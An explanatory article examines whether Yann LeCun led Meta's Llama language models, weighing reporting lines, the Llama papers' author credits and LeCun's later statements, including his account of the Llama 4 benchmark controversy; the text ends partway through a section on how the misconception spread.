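# Did Yann LeCun Lead Meta's Llama Models?

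## LeCun's job at Meta and what "leading Llama" could mean

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, was Chief AI Scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from 2018 to the end of 2025. In those years Meta released Llama, a family of AI language models. LeCun did not run Llama, though many people assume he did. A small team in Meta's research lab built the first Llama, a separate product organisation built the later ones, and LeCun managed neither group. He did argue inside the company for the open release of Llama 2.

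The question matters because LeCun is one of the best-known critics of large language models like Llama. People hear his criticism differently if they believe he spent years in charge of building one.

LeCun's scientific standing partly explains why people assume he led Llama. At Bell Labs, from the late 1980s, he developed convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise images from examples. Banks adopted his system for reading handwritten digits, and at one point it processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, the many-layered learning systems behind nearly all current AI. When someone with that record has "chief" in their job title, outsiders tend to assume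 that the company's main AI product is that person's work.

Llama is a family of large language models (LLMs) that Meta released between February 2023 and April 2025. An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and chatbots run on these models. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and anyone who has those numbers can run and modify the model. Meta let others download Llama's weights, while OpenAI and Google kept those of their leading models private. Meta's practice is called open weights, though Meta and LeCun usually say "open source".

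LeCun's own research went in another direction. He wants to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. They would learn from video and spatial data as well as text. LeCun has said the approach may need about a decade to mature, and has argued that LLMs will never reason and plan at a human level, as Smith reports.

### From director to Chief AI Scientist

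LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013, after CEO Mark Zuckerberg offered him what Quartz called a blank check to build the world's best AI research lab. He became the founding director of that lab, Facebook AI Research, or FAIR (the F later stood for "Fundamental"). By early 2018, FAIR had roughly 100 staff in six locations. The San Mateo Daily Journal noted when LeCun left that much of FAIR's work had no direct tie to commercial products.

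LeCun's departure as head of the lab became public on 23 January 2018. Quartz broke the news, and LeCun and the incoming executive, Jérôme Pesenti, confirmed it on Facebook the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018). Pesenti took charge of both FAIR and the Applied Machine Learning group, which put AI into products such as the News Feed. LeCun became Chief AI Scientist.

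Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* gives a correction, apparently from LeCun himself, to the claim in most of the press that Pesenti replaced him. According to the correction, Pesenti was filling a new post, vice president of AI, one level above FAIR, and FAIR's management had changed some months earlier. That would fit the biography in Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026), which dates the directorship from 2013 to 2017. In his farewell post of November 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, LeCun counted five years as founding director and seven as Chief AI Scientist. Five full years from December 2013 would run to the end of 2018, which the news reports of January 2018 rule out, so the figure works only as a count of calendar years. The difference doesn't matter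 for Llama, since the first model appeared in February 2023, about five years after LeCun gave up the directorship on any of these datings.

The new title was vaguer than the old one. LeCun told Quartz that his strength lay in setting research goals and developing new techniques with other researchers. He had also been managing more than a hundred people and acting as the company's AI evangelist, and was "quite happy to hand that over". Analytics India Magazine also reported that he would work on scientific direction, but it included AI strategy and external "evangelism" in the new job, which contradicts what he told Quartz about giving up the evangelist role. In practice he kept at least that role, speaking publicly about AI for the rest of his time at Meta.

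In 2018 LeCun reported to Pesenti, who reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. LeCun later reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. That arrangement ended in 2025, after Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL).

| Period | LeCun's post | LeCun's manager |
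|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to about January 2018 | Founding director of FAIR | Mike Schroepfer, chief technology officer |
| From January 2018 | Chief AI Scientist | Jérôme Pesenti, vice president of AI |
| Later, until the 2025 reorganisation | Chief AI Scientist | Chris Cox, chief product officer |
| From mid-2025 to the end of the year | Chief AI Scientist | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |

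LeCun played down the last of these changes. In an interview reported in VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, he said Wang did not actively direct his work: "You don't tell a researcher what ..."

LeCun's control of FAIR's research agenda is weak evidence that he led Llama. *Facebook Names Former IBM Watson Executive as Head of AI Group* (Frier, 2018) reported that, according to a Facebook spokesman, LeCun would still "set the scientific agenda for the group", and Quartz wrote that he would keep control of FAIR's research direction. FAIR later produced the first Llama, so perhaps it belonged to LeCun's agenda. But an agenda for a lab of a hundred or more scientists sets broad priorities, and a team can start a project that the chief scientist neither proposed nor much believes in. If nobody tells a researcher what to do, as LeCun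 said when discussing Wang, then he too had only loose control over other people's projects at FAIR. Any authority he kept in 2018 was also over research, while a product organisation that Meta set up outside FAIR in 2023 built Llama 2, 3 and 4.

### Two chief scientists at one company

The ambiguity in LeCun's title became public on 25 July 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT who had joined from OpenAI the month before, was now chief scientist of MSL. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab" and work directly with him and Wang. Observers asked whether Meta had demoted LeCun, who was already its chief AI scientist.

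LeCun answered on LinkedIn the same day. He wrote that his role as chief scientist for FAIR "has always been focused on long-term AI ..." and on finding the field's next paradigms, and that neither his role nor FAIR's mission had changed. Zuckerberg and Wang both confirmed this on their own accounts, according to *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*, a Business Insider article from that week. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) cites a person familiar with the matter, who likewise said that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang.

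Newspapers, and LeCun himself on his social media profile, usually wrote "Chief AI Scientist at Meta", which sounds like authority over all of the company's AI. Meta's profile page, *Yann LeCun*, gives his title as "Chief AI Scientist for Facebook AI Research (FAIR)", and the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, also ties the post to FAIR. By July 2025 FAIR was one part of MSL, alongside the groups for foundation models and products. LeCun was therefore chief scientist of one lab within MSL, while the newcomer was chief scientist of the whole division.

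LeCun had an interest in describing the job this way, since he would otherwise have had to concede a demotion. "Always" may also be a little strong, since Analytics India Magazine included AI strategy in its account of the post. But the core of the statement matches what Facebook and LeCun had said seven years earlier, before Llama existed. The old reading still persisted in the press. A photo caption in the article that carried the clarification describes LeCun as "leading" FAIR, and earlier that year a heise online headline had gone further and called him "Meta's head of AI."

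His assurance about FAIR's mission soon stopped being accurate. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun gave two reasons for leaving Meta when he spoke at the VivaTech conference in 2026. One was that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab in 2025 to develop frontier models and bridge FAIR and the Llama organisation, and FAIR ended up working towards the new unit's short-term objectives. The other was talk of restricting what FAIR could publish. LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2025), and stayed until the end of the year. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to work on world models.

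### Four meanings of "led"

Much of the disagreement over whether LeCun led Llama comes from the word "led." It may mean that he managed the teams, contributed technically, influenced Meta's decisions about the models, or spoke for the models in public. A person can do any one of these without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Most people take "leading Llama" to mean managing it. A manager would have hired the researchers, divided up the work, argued for computing time, set deadlines and answered to Zuckerberg for the result. Reporting lines are the best evidence on this, and they count against the claim. LeCun had stopped running FAIR years before the first Llama. In a November 2025 post, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025), he attributed the later models to Meta's GenAI product organisation,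 which he never headed.

Technical contribution means designing the model, preparing the training text, writing the code and running the experiments. Author lists usually record who did this work. Meta's profile of LeCun lists about twenty of his papers, none of which is a Llama paper. Two concern language models. One surveys ways to extend them with reasoning and tools, and the other presents GAIA, a test for AI assistants. LeCun says he had no technical influence on Llama, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

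LeCun clearly contributed to Llama in a looser sense, since he helped found modern deep learning and built the lab where Llama began. But his early research also underlies OpenAI's and Google's models, and nobody says he led those. He deserves credit for founding the lab, but that does not mean he directed every project its staff took up a decade later.

LeCun's best claim to have led Llama is his influence on company decisions. At VivaTech he described weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to open Llama 2, in which he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release. By his account, Zuckerberg settled it by saying, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." LeCun was recalling this about three years later, and the story flatters him, but his claim is fairly modest, since he gives Bosworth equal credit and says Zuckerberg made the decision.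 The debate was also about whether to release a model that another group had built, so LeCun's part in it doesn't show that he had any say in how the model was trained or how good it was.

The remaining sense of "leading Llama" is speaking for it in public. LeCun was a prominent advocate of open release, and his fame guaranteed an audience. But he was an odd spokesman, because he told the same audiences that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence. He also wasn't the only spokesman. When Joelle Pineau, who had begun directing FAIR in 2023, announced her resignation in April 2025, ABC News' *Meta's head of AI research stepping down* called her "the face" of Meta's open-source approach and gave Llama as the example. If public advocacy made someone Llama's leader, Pineau would have at least as good a claim as LeCun.

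## What papers and company records show about who built Llama

Meta published a technical paper for each of the first three generations of Llama, crediting the people who built the models. LeCun is not an author of any of these papers, and he appears once in their credits, in the acknowledgements of the Llama 3 paper. Meta released Llama 4 with an announcement and short technical summaries, but no such paper.

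| Model | Release | Sizes (parameters) | Organisation on the paper | People credited | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Meta AI | 14 authors | Absent |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | GenAI, Meta | 68 authors | Absent |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 (version 3.1 on 23 July) | 8, 70 and, from version 3.1, 405 billion | Llama Team, AI @ Meta | About 560 contributors | Thanked for support |
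| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | No paper | No official list | Absent from an unofficial list |

### A small research team

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tried to get strong results from fairly small models by training them on more text than usual. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most tests. All fourteen authors gave their affiliation as "Meta AI", a broader name than FAIR, and the byline mentions neither FAIR nor Paris, where most of the team worked. However, they put their code in Meta's "facebookresearch" account on the software-sharing site GitHub. The paper names no project leader but lists five authors as contacts, including Hugo Touvron and Guillaume Lample.

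The timing also points to the research lab. The team estimated that it had used 2,048 graphics processors for about five months to develop the models. Counting back from February 2023 puts the start of the work no later than about September 2022, before Meta had a product organisation for generative AI.

People other than LeCun ran FAIR in the Llama years. Jérôme Pesenti, who oversaw the lab, left Meta in 2022. Joelle Pineau directed FAIR from 2023 until May 2025, and Rob Fergus, one of the lab's co-founders, succeeded her.

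Touvron and colleagues thank fourteen people by name in their acknowledgements, mostly for specific technical help such as keeping the training runs stable or removing duplicate text. LeCun isn't among them, which is good evidence that he did no hands-on work on the model. It is much weaker evidence about whether he encouraged the project, because the authors didn't thank any of Meta's senior executives either.

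### The move to GenAI

Zuckerberg announced the GenAI organisation on 27 February 2023, three days after the release of Llama 1. It combined generative AI teams from across the company. Ahmad Al-Dahle headed it and reported to Chris Cox rather than to LeCun. Cox was also LeCun's manager for a time.

Llama 2 came out less than five months later, and its paper carries the new organisation's name. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that no openly released model could yet replace closed "product" models such as ChatGPT, so they put much of their effort into a version tuned for conversation. Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2, whereas the first Llama had been for approved researchers only.

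The appendix to the Llama 2 paper is the clearest record of who led any Llama model. It lists seven people under "Science and Engineering Leadership", including Touvron, Louis Martin and Thomas Scialom. Another six, including Sergey Edunov and Angela Fan, are listed under "Technical and Management Leadership". The authors also thank the "GenAI executive team", Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, for "their leadership and support". LeCun is not in these credits, and Pineau is credited only as one of five early reviewers of the paper.

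These leadership credits matter more than the author list, because a person could be in charge of Llama without being an author. Al-Dahle ran the whole organisation but isn't one of the 68 authors. LeCun's absence from the list therefore wouldn't by itself rule out a similar role. But Touvron and colleagues also named the managers above them, and LeCun is not among those managers.

### What carried over from FAIR

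Broadly, FAIR built Llama 1 and GenAI built the rest, but people and methods crossed from one to the other. Six of the fourteen Llama 1 authors also co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, and three of them, Touvron, Naman Goyal and Aurelien Rodriguez, are among its thirteen named leaders. The paper also thanks Armand Joulin, Edouard Grave, Timothée Lacroix and Lample as "members of the original Llama team who helped get this work started". So Llama 2 seems to have begun with the research team, and the product organisation then took it over and finished it.

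By then the original team was breaking up. Lample and Lacroix left Meta in 2023 to co-found Mistral AI, a French company that builds competing models, and over time more than half of the fourteen left. The papers' author lists do not reliably show who had left. Baptiste Rozière, for example, worked on Llama 1 and is not listed on the Llama 2 paper, but was a core contributor to Llama 3.

GenAI also drew on a second group of Meta researchers, who had built Galactica, a language model for scientific text. Meta released Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days because it produced racist and inaccurate material. Eight of Galactica's nine authors later co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, and three of them, Scialom, Guillem Cucurull and Robert Stojnic, were among Llama 2's leaders.

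For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues kept Llama 1's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, along with most of its architecture and training settings. They trained on 40% more text, doubled the amount of text the model could consider at once, and changed the larger versions to make them more efficient to run. They did part of the training on Meta's Research Super Cluster, and the code went into the same GitHub research account as Llama 1's.

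Llama 3 kept some of this earlier work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture similar to those of the first two generations and attributes the gains mainly to better data and larger scale. To select good web pages, the team tried a filter that estimated whether Wikipedia would cite a page, an idea from Llama 1. One version used fastText, a text classifier described in a paper whose first author was Joulin.

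All this shows that FAIR influenced the later models, but it doesn't show that LeCun did. He didn't manage the researchers who moved, and the methods they took with them were not part of his research programme. He did have personal links to the people involved. Scialom, one of the leaders of Llama 2, co-wrote both of the language-model papers on LeCun's Meta profile. They could easily have discussed Llama, but co-writing two papers is not evidence that LeCun directed Scialom's work at GenAI.

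### The thanks in the Llama 3 paper

By 2024 the project had grown so much that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* divided its credits by time worked. It lists about 235 "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and some 320 other "contributors", who worked on it for at least a fifth. The byline is "Llama Team, AI @ Meta" and doesn't mention GenAI, but the names show clear continuity, since all thirteen leaders of Llama 2 are core contributors, as is Al-Dahle.

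LeCun is in neither group. In a separate sentence, the team thanks him and eight others for "their invaluable support for Llama 3". That sentence lists Zuckerberg first, then Cox and Al-Dahle, and also includes Pineau. Another paragraph thanks well over a hundred people for "helpful contributions", but not LeCun.

The nine people thanked in this sentence gave very different kinds of help, so LeCun's place beside the executives who controlled the project is weak evidence that he led it. Ash Jhaveri, for example, appears in the Llama 2 credits as part of the partnerships team. The team thanked Al-Dahle for support and also counted him as a core contributor, but it only thanked LeCun. He was probably a senior colleague who backed the project, and perhaps helped it get resources or approval, without working on it for any substantial part of its life.

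The sentence doesn't specify what support he gave. The papers are good evidence of who did sustained work and, for Llama 2, of who had formal responsibility, but they seldom record informal advice or arguments made in meetings. By LeCun's own account, he pressed Meta's leaders to release Llama 2 openly, yet the Llama 2 paper doesn't mention him. If that account is right, he influenced an important decision about the model without appearing in its credits. He could have influenced other decisions in the same way, and only emails, minutes or testimony from people who were present could settle that.

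### Llama 4 and the reorganisation of 2025

Llama 4 is harder to attribute to specific people. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. Each uses 17 billion at a time, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, but never released it.

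*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is the closest thing to a technical paper on Llama 4, but it was compiled from public material independently of Meta. It ends with a long list of contributors and doesn't explain where the names come from. LeCun is not on the list. Three of the Llama 1 authors (Touvron, Goyal and Xavier Martinet) and eight of the thirteen leaders of Llama 2 are, which suggests that it is a plausible record of the team. But Al-Dahle is also missing, although he headed GenAI when the model came out. LeCun's absence therefore suggests that he did no technical work on Llama 4, but it doesn't show whether he had a management role. GenAI's chain of command, which ran from Al-Dahle to Cox, is better evidence about management.

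The release went badly. In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. The score came from an "experimental chat" version tuned for conversation, not the model that anyone could download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which would have inflated its results on other benchmarks. Al-Dahle publicly denied this.

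People often conflate the two complaints, but they differ in seriousness and in how well the evidence supports them. Meta itself disclosed that the LMArena version was experimental, so the dispute was over how misleading the comparison was. The charge of training on test questions remained an accusation. It was damaging partly because Meta had described its safeguards a year earlier. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a separate team with strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of the training data had prepared that data for Llama 3, and only researchers who had no part in developing the model could run the human evaluations. Without a comparable paper for Llama 4, outsiders couldn't tell whether GenAI had kept those safeguards.

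The organisation that built and submitted the model was responsible for the tests. FAIR had its own management and didn't run the release.

Zuckerberg was reportedly unhappy with Llama 4, and Meta delayed Behemoth while its leaders worried about how capable the model was. On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced MSL under Wang, with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, in charge of AI products. In August Meta divided MSL into four groups. Wang led TBD Lab, which took over the large language models, and Friedman led products and applied research. FAIR was the third group, and the fourth built the computing infrastructure.

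This reorganisation came almost three months after the last Llama release. It can make LeCun look closer to Llama than he was, because it put FAIR and the company's main language models in one division for the first time since 2023. TBD Lab worked on Llama's successors. In April 2026, after LeCun had left, the division released Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in Meta's own assistant.

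## What LeCun has said about his part in Llama

LeCun's clearest denial that he worked on Llama dates from 27 November 2025, nearly three years after the first model came out. By then Llama 4 had disappointed, and about a week earlier he had confirmed that he was leaving Meta. No comparable denial from 2023, 2024 or the first half of 2025 is known, though he posts and gives interviews so often that he may well have made one in passing. His LinkedIn statement of July 2025 was about his title and FAIR's mission. It probably did little to correct the mistaken belief that he led Llama, since the article that reported it, *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*, also credited FAIR with the 2023 release of Llama.

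### The denial of November 2025

LeCun said in a post on X that he had not worked directly on any Llama model, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He said that about a dozen researchers at FAIR's Paris office built Llama 1, and that GenAI, which was separate from FAIR, built Llama 2, 3 and 4. His own contribution, he said, was to push for Meta to open-source Llama 2. He added that since stepping down as head of FAIR in 2018, he had concentrated on self-supervised learning for video, world models and planning.

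The Llama papers support this account of who built the models. LeCun's description of his own research can mislead, though, because Llama also depends on self-supervised learning. In this method, a system learns from raw data by predicting parts of it, without hand-labelled examples. An LLM does this when it predicts the next word in a text. LeCun had long promoted the general method, but he wanted to apply it mainly to video. He could therefore favour the way Llama learned without having helped build it.

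It is less clear whether he meant that the release of Llama 2 was his only contribution. Blockchain.News published two summaries of the post on the same day, and called the release his "main contribution" in one and his "sole contribution" in the other. The difference affects how to read the Llama 3 team's thanks in 2024 for his "invaluable support". If the release was his main contribution, he may have helped with Llama 3 in some smaller way. If it was his only one, the team was either being polite or thanking him for the kind of public and internal advocacy he had already done for Llama 2.

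### The *Financial Times* interview

LeCun spoke more freely over lunch in Paris, shortly before he left Meta. The *Financial Times* published Heikkilä's interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, in January 2026, and Ars Technica republished it. Heikkilä wrote that ChatGPT had set off a "frantic scramble" at Meta and that the company's leaders staked everything on Llama. Zuckerberg then set up the generative AI unit to turn research into products faster. Heikkilä's account simplifies the history a little, since the Llama 1 team had started work before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

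LeCun said that Zuckerberg later put more pressure on GenAI to develop and deploy AI quickly, and that communication broke down. He said that his side had plenty of new ideas for GenAI to use, but that GenAI stuck to what was "essentially safe and proved". This remark fits his denial well, because someone in charge of Llama would be unlikely to complain that its developers had ignored his side's ideas.

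However, if communication broke down, there must have been some before, so FAIR's researchers, and perhaps LeCun himself, probably talked with GenAI about the earlier models.

LeCun blamed GenAI's caution for Llama's decline: "When you do this, you fall behind." That explanation suits him, because he was chief scientist of the lab whose ideas GenAI had passed over. He didn't tell Heikkilä which ideas he meant, so nobody can judge whether they would have improved Llama 4. But he has a point about the caution. The main change in Llama 4's design was the mixture of experts, which other companies had already used successfully.

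The interview drew most attention for LeCun's remarks about Llama 4's test results. He told Heikkilä that they "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Meta had already disclosed in April 2025 that its LMArena score came from an experimental version, but LeCun spoke of benchmarks in the plural, which suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena. He did not say that anyone had trained the model on test questions, a more serious accusation that Al-Dahle had denied.

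When outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's results, Al-Dahle had also blamed differences between the cloud services running the models, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Both men could be right, since a badly configured cloud service would lower outsiders' scores and a specially tuned version would raise the scores Meta advertised.

When LeCun said "fudged", he was talking about what a team in another organisation had done. People may take the word as a confession by someone who was responsible, especially as Heikkilä wrote that LeCun "admits" it. If he really had nothing to do with building Llama 4, he probably learned about the testing from colleagues or the press, and his remark is weaker evidence about the benchmarks than "admits" implies.

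LeCun said that Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole of GenAI. LeCun kept his post, and Zuckerberg publicly confirmed that LeCun's role had not changed. This is modest evidence that Zuckerberg didn't hold him responsible for Llama 4, but LeCun also got a new manager that summer, and Meta may have had other reasons to keep a Turing Award winner.

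### "Zero technical influence"

In May 2026 LeCun discussed his part in Llama again on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast hosted by Jacob Effron, a partner at the venture capital firm Redpoint. The episode, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), came out about four months after he left Meta. The podcast's makers wrote in the episode description that he had "zero technical influence on Llama, contrary to public narrative". This is their wording, and LeCun may not have put it as bluntly.

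He also described innovation as a chain from open-ended research to finished products, according to *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of the episode. He said many companies fail because their research and product development are poorly aligned. He thought FAIR had become isolated within Meta, and that the rest of the company had missed opportunities by not taking up FAIR's ideas. He had made the same complaint to Heikkilä about Llama specifically.

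### The decision to release Llama 2

LeCun claims one contribution to Llama, and his account of it has become more detailed over time. In his November 2025 post, he wrote simply that he had pushed for Llama 2 to be open. In the *Financial Times*, Heikkilä wrote that he "insisted the model was released openly", which sounds as though he could set terms. French Tech Journal reported the fullest version, which he gave to the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech in June 2026. In that version, he was one of several voices in weekly debates that Zuckerberg finally settled in favour of LeCun and Bosworth.

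The VivaTech version is the most believable of the three because it has the most detail and gives LeCun the least power. He also named Bosworth, who could still contradict him. "Insisted" was Heikkilä's word rather than a quotation, and LeCun could have insisted on something that someone else had to decide.

The debates probably took place between the limited release of Llama 1 in February 2023 and the launch of Llama 2 that July. The stakes were higher than with Llama 1 because other companies would be free to build products on a model that Meta had paid to develop. LeCun didn't name the people who opposed the release or give their reasons, at least in French Tech Journal's report.

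LeCun cared about openness well before Llama. Heikkilä reports that when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, he agreed to come only if he could keep his professorship at New York University, he didn't have to move to California, and the new lab made its research results public. Publishing research is a smaller step than giving away a commercial model, but that last condition makes it easier to believe that he fought for the release of Llama 2 ten years later.

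LeCun's public case for open models is mainly political. He made it in a keynote at the UN Open Source Week in 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant is free of bias. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, he argued, they will shape what everyone else reads, harming democracy and cultural and linguistic diversity. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, but they could adapt an open one. He also made a commercial argument. In the late 1990s, companies that ran websites bought proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems, but within a few years cheap hardware and open-source software had replaced those systems. LeCun expects the same to happen in AI. He may have made similar arguments to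 Meta's leaders in 2023, though he hasn't described what he told them in any detail.

LeCun called the release of Llama 2 a "watershed" that "changed the entire industry", and Heikkilä wrote that the model became the gold standard among powerful open models. The decision to release it went up to Zuckerberg, so even Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, could not have made it alone. LeCun's success in the debate shows that he had influence with Meta's top executives.

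LeCun didn't always persuade the same executives. In the UN keynote he said that for almost three years he had been promoting a plan for many countries to train one open model together. Each country or institution would digitise its own cultural material, train on it locally, and share only the resulting parameters, not the data. LeCun tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important part in this, "but that didn't quite fly". After he left the company, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI, started the plan without Meta under the name Project Tapestry.

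Despite LeCun's victory on Llama 2, Meta had become much more closed by the time he told the story at VivaTech, and Chinese laboratories were leading in open models. Levy remarked that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch. LeCun answered, "Carrying the PyTorch", a pun on the name of the open-source software FAIR had created for building neural networks.

### How well the versions agree

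The public knows LeCun's denials mostly through paraphrases, which differ in how much involvement they rule out. The weakest is in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, an article about the *Financial Times* interview. According to the article, LeCun had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM project since the original Llama shipped.

| Version of the denial | Whose wording | What it leaves open |
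|---|---|---|
| He did not work on any Llama model | Blockchain.News, summarising his post | Advice, encouragement and a voice in company decisions |
| He had almost nothing to do with the LLM project after the original Llama | The Decoder, paraphrasing a remark | Some part in Llama 1 and a small part later |
| He had no technical influence on Llama | The makers of Unsupervised Learning | A voice in decisions about release, staff or money |

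LeCun argued for the release of Llama 2, which would explain the "almost" in The Decoder's version. That gave him some involvement in the project, though it wasn't work on the model.

The words "since the original Llama" are harder to explain, because they suggest that he had more to do with Llama 1. He may have meant only that Llama 1 came from FAIR, where he was chief scientist, and that the project then moved to another organisation. He could also have encouraged the Paris team or discussed its plans without working on the model. But if he had helped to design or train Llama 1, his November post would be false, and the Llama 1 paper would have left him out of acknowledgements that thank people for quite small technical favours. The Decoder's sentence loosely paraphrases a remark that it doesn't quote or date, so it cannot outweigh the paper.

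The claim of "zero technical influence" is the broadest and the hardest to defend literally. A chief scientist who talks to colleagues for years will influence some of them, and several of Llama's developers had come from FAIR. The claim is reasonable if it means that he made none of the decisions about Llama's design, data or training. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that he worked on none of the models.

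### Reasons to doubt him and reasons to believe him

By the time LeCun made these statements, he had good reasons to distance himself from Llama. Llama 4 had failed publicly, and critics had accused Meta of gaming its tests. He was also raising money for AMI Labs on the argument that LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Investors might have hesitated to back him if they thought he had just spent three years leading an LLM project that ended badly. His clear denial also looks awkwardly late, since he could have corrected people just as easily while they were praising Llama. He may have seen no need to until they began to blame him.

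But LeCun could have given a more flattering account by taking some credit for building Llama 1 and Llama 2, which people admired, and disowning only Llama 4. Instead, he said he had no part in building any of them. He did claim credit for the release of Llama 2, the most celebrated decision in Llama's history, and that claim warrants more caution than his denial.

He also made the denial while still employed at Meta, where hundreds of people knew who had worked on Llama. More than half of the Llama 1 authors had left by then and had little reason to protect him or the company. None of them seems to have contradicted him in public, but this is only weak evidence that the denial is true, since few people bother to dispute a former colleague's modest account of his own work.

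Meta's executives have said little that directly confirms LeCun's account. Zuckerberg and Wang confirmed in July 2025 that LeCun's role had not changed, but they were talking about his position at FAIR. Al-Dahle's known comments on Llama 4 concern the model's quality and its test results. Neither Bosworth nor Zuckerberg appears to have publicly described the debates over Llama 2, so that story still depends on LeCun's word.

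The denial has better support, because much of the evidence for it predates his motive to avoid blame for a later model. The teams behind the first three generations of Llama published their credits in 2023 and 2024, before Meta released that model.

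## How the mistake spreads and which arguments depend on it

LeCun helped create the impression that he led Llama. He announced Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 with celebratory social media posts, from a profile that listed him as Chief AI Scientist at Meta. He did nothing improper, since companies like their well-known employees to promote new products, and he believed in open release. But more people probably saw the posts than read the credits in the Llama papers, and many would have assumed that he was announcing his own work.

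He also said "we" when talking about Meta's language models. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, quotes him explaining on X that Meta had restricted access to Llama 1 because people had responded with vitriol the "last time we made an LLM available to everyone". He was referring to Galactica, which he hadn't built either. Employees often say "we" to mean their company, but readers can easily mistake this for a claim to have helped build the models.

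Interviewers encouraged the same reading. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman introduced LeCun by saying that "he and Meta AI" had open-sourced many of "their biggest models", and named Llama 2 and the coming Llama 3. This fairly describes what LeCun campaigned for, but it makes him sound like a co-owner of the models. At a World Economic Forum session, the moderator Ina Fried asked LeCun how he was trying to focus "your work and the development at Meta" so that AI would benefit humanity, although he controlled only his own work.

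A reorganisation in January 2024 added to the confusion. FAIR and the GenAI organisation stayed separate and only shared a boss, Cox, according to Goldman. But Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME in February that Meta had moved LeCun "and his team" into the applied arm of the company, which built new products, so a reader could reasonably conclude that LeCun's team now worked on Llama.

Headline writers added to the confusion by shortening LeCun's title. In May 2024 the *Financial Times* ran an article called *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, which also mentioned that Meta had launched Llama 3 the month before. Fortune (2026) still called him the "former Meta AI chief", although by then Meta had given Wang the title of chief AI officer.

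Some reports got his career wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) dates his appointment as chief AI scientist to 2013, which merges his two jobs, even though the same site had covered his change of role in 2018. In Tom's Hardware's *Meta's 'godfather of AI' departs the company to form his own startup*, also from November 2025, Jon Martindale described FAIR as "led by LeCun" and called him the head of Meta's AI research, although Rob Fergus had been running FAIR since May. Martindale knew that LeCun had gone from director to chief AI scientist, but seems to have thought the new job still meant running the lab. The correct history was easy to find, for example in an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in April 2025.

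None of these writers claimed that LeCun ran Llama. But if he was in charge of Meta's AI research and Llama was Meta's best-known AI, it seems obvious that he did, and some journalists drew that conclusion in early 2026.

### How one interview changed in the retelling

The clearest case began with Heikkilä's interview in the *Financial Times*. Landymore retold it for the technology site Futurism in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* and gave no other source for the history of Llama. The two accounts differ on the points that matter here.

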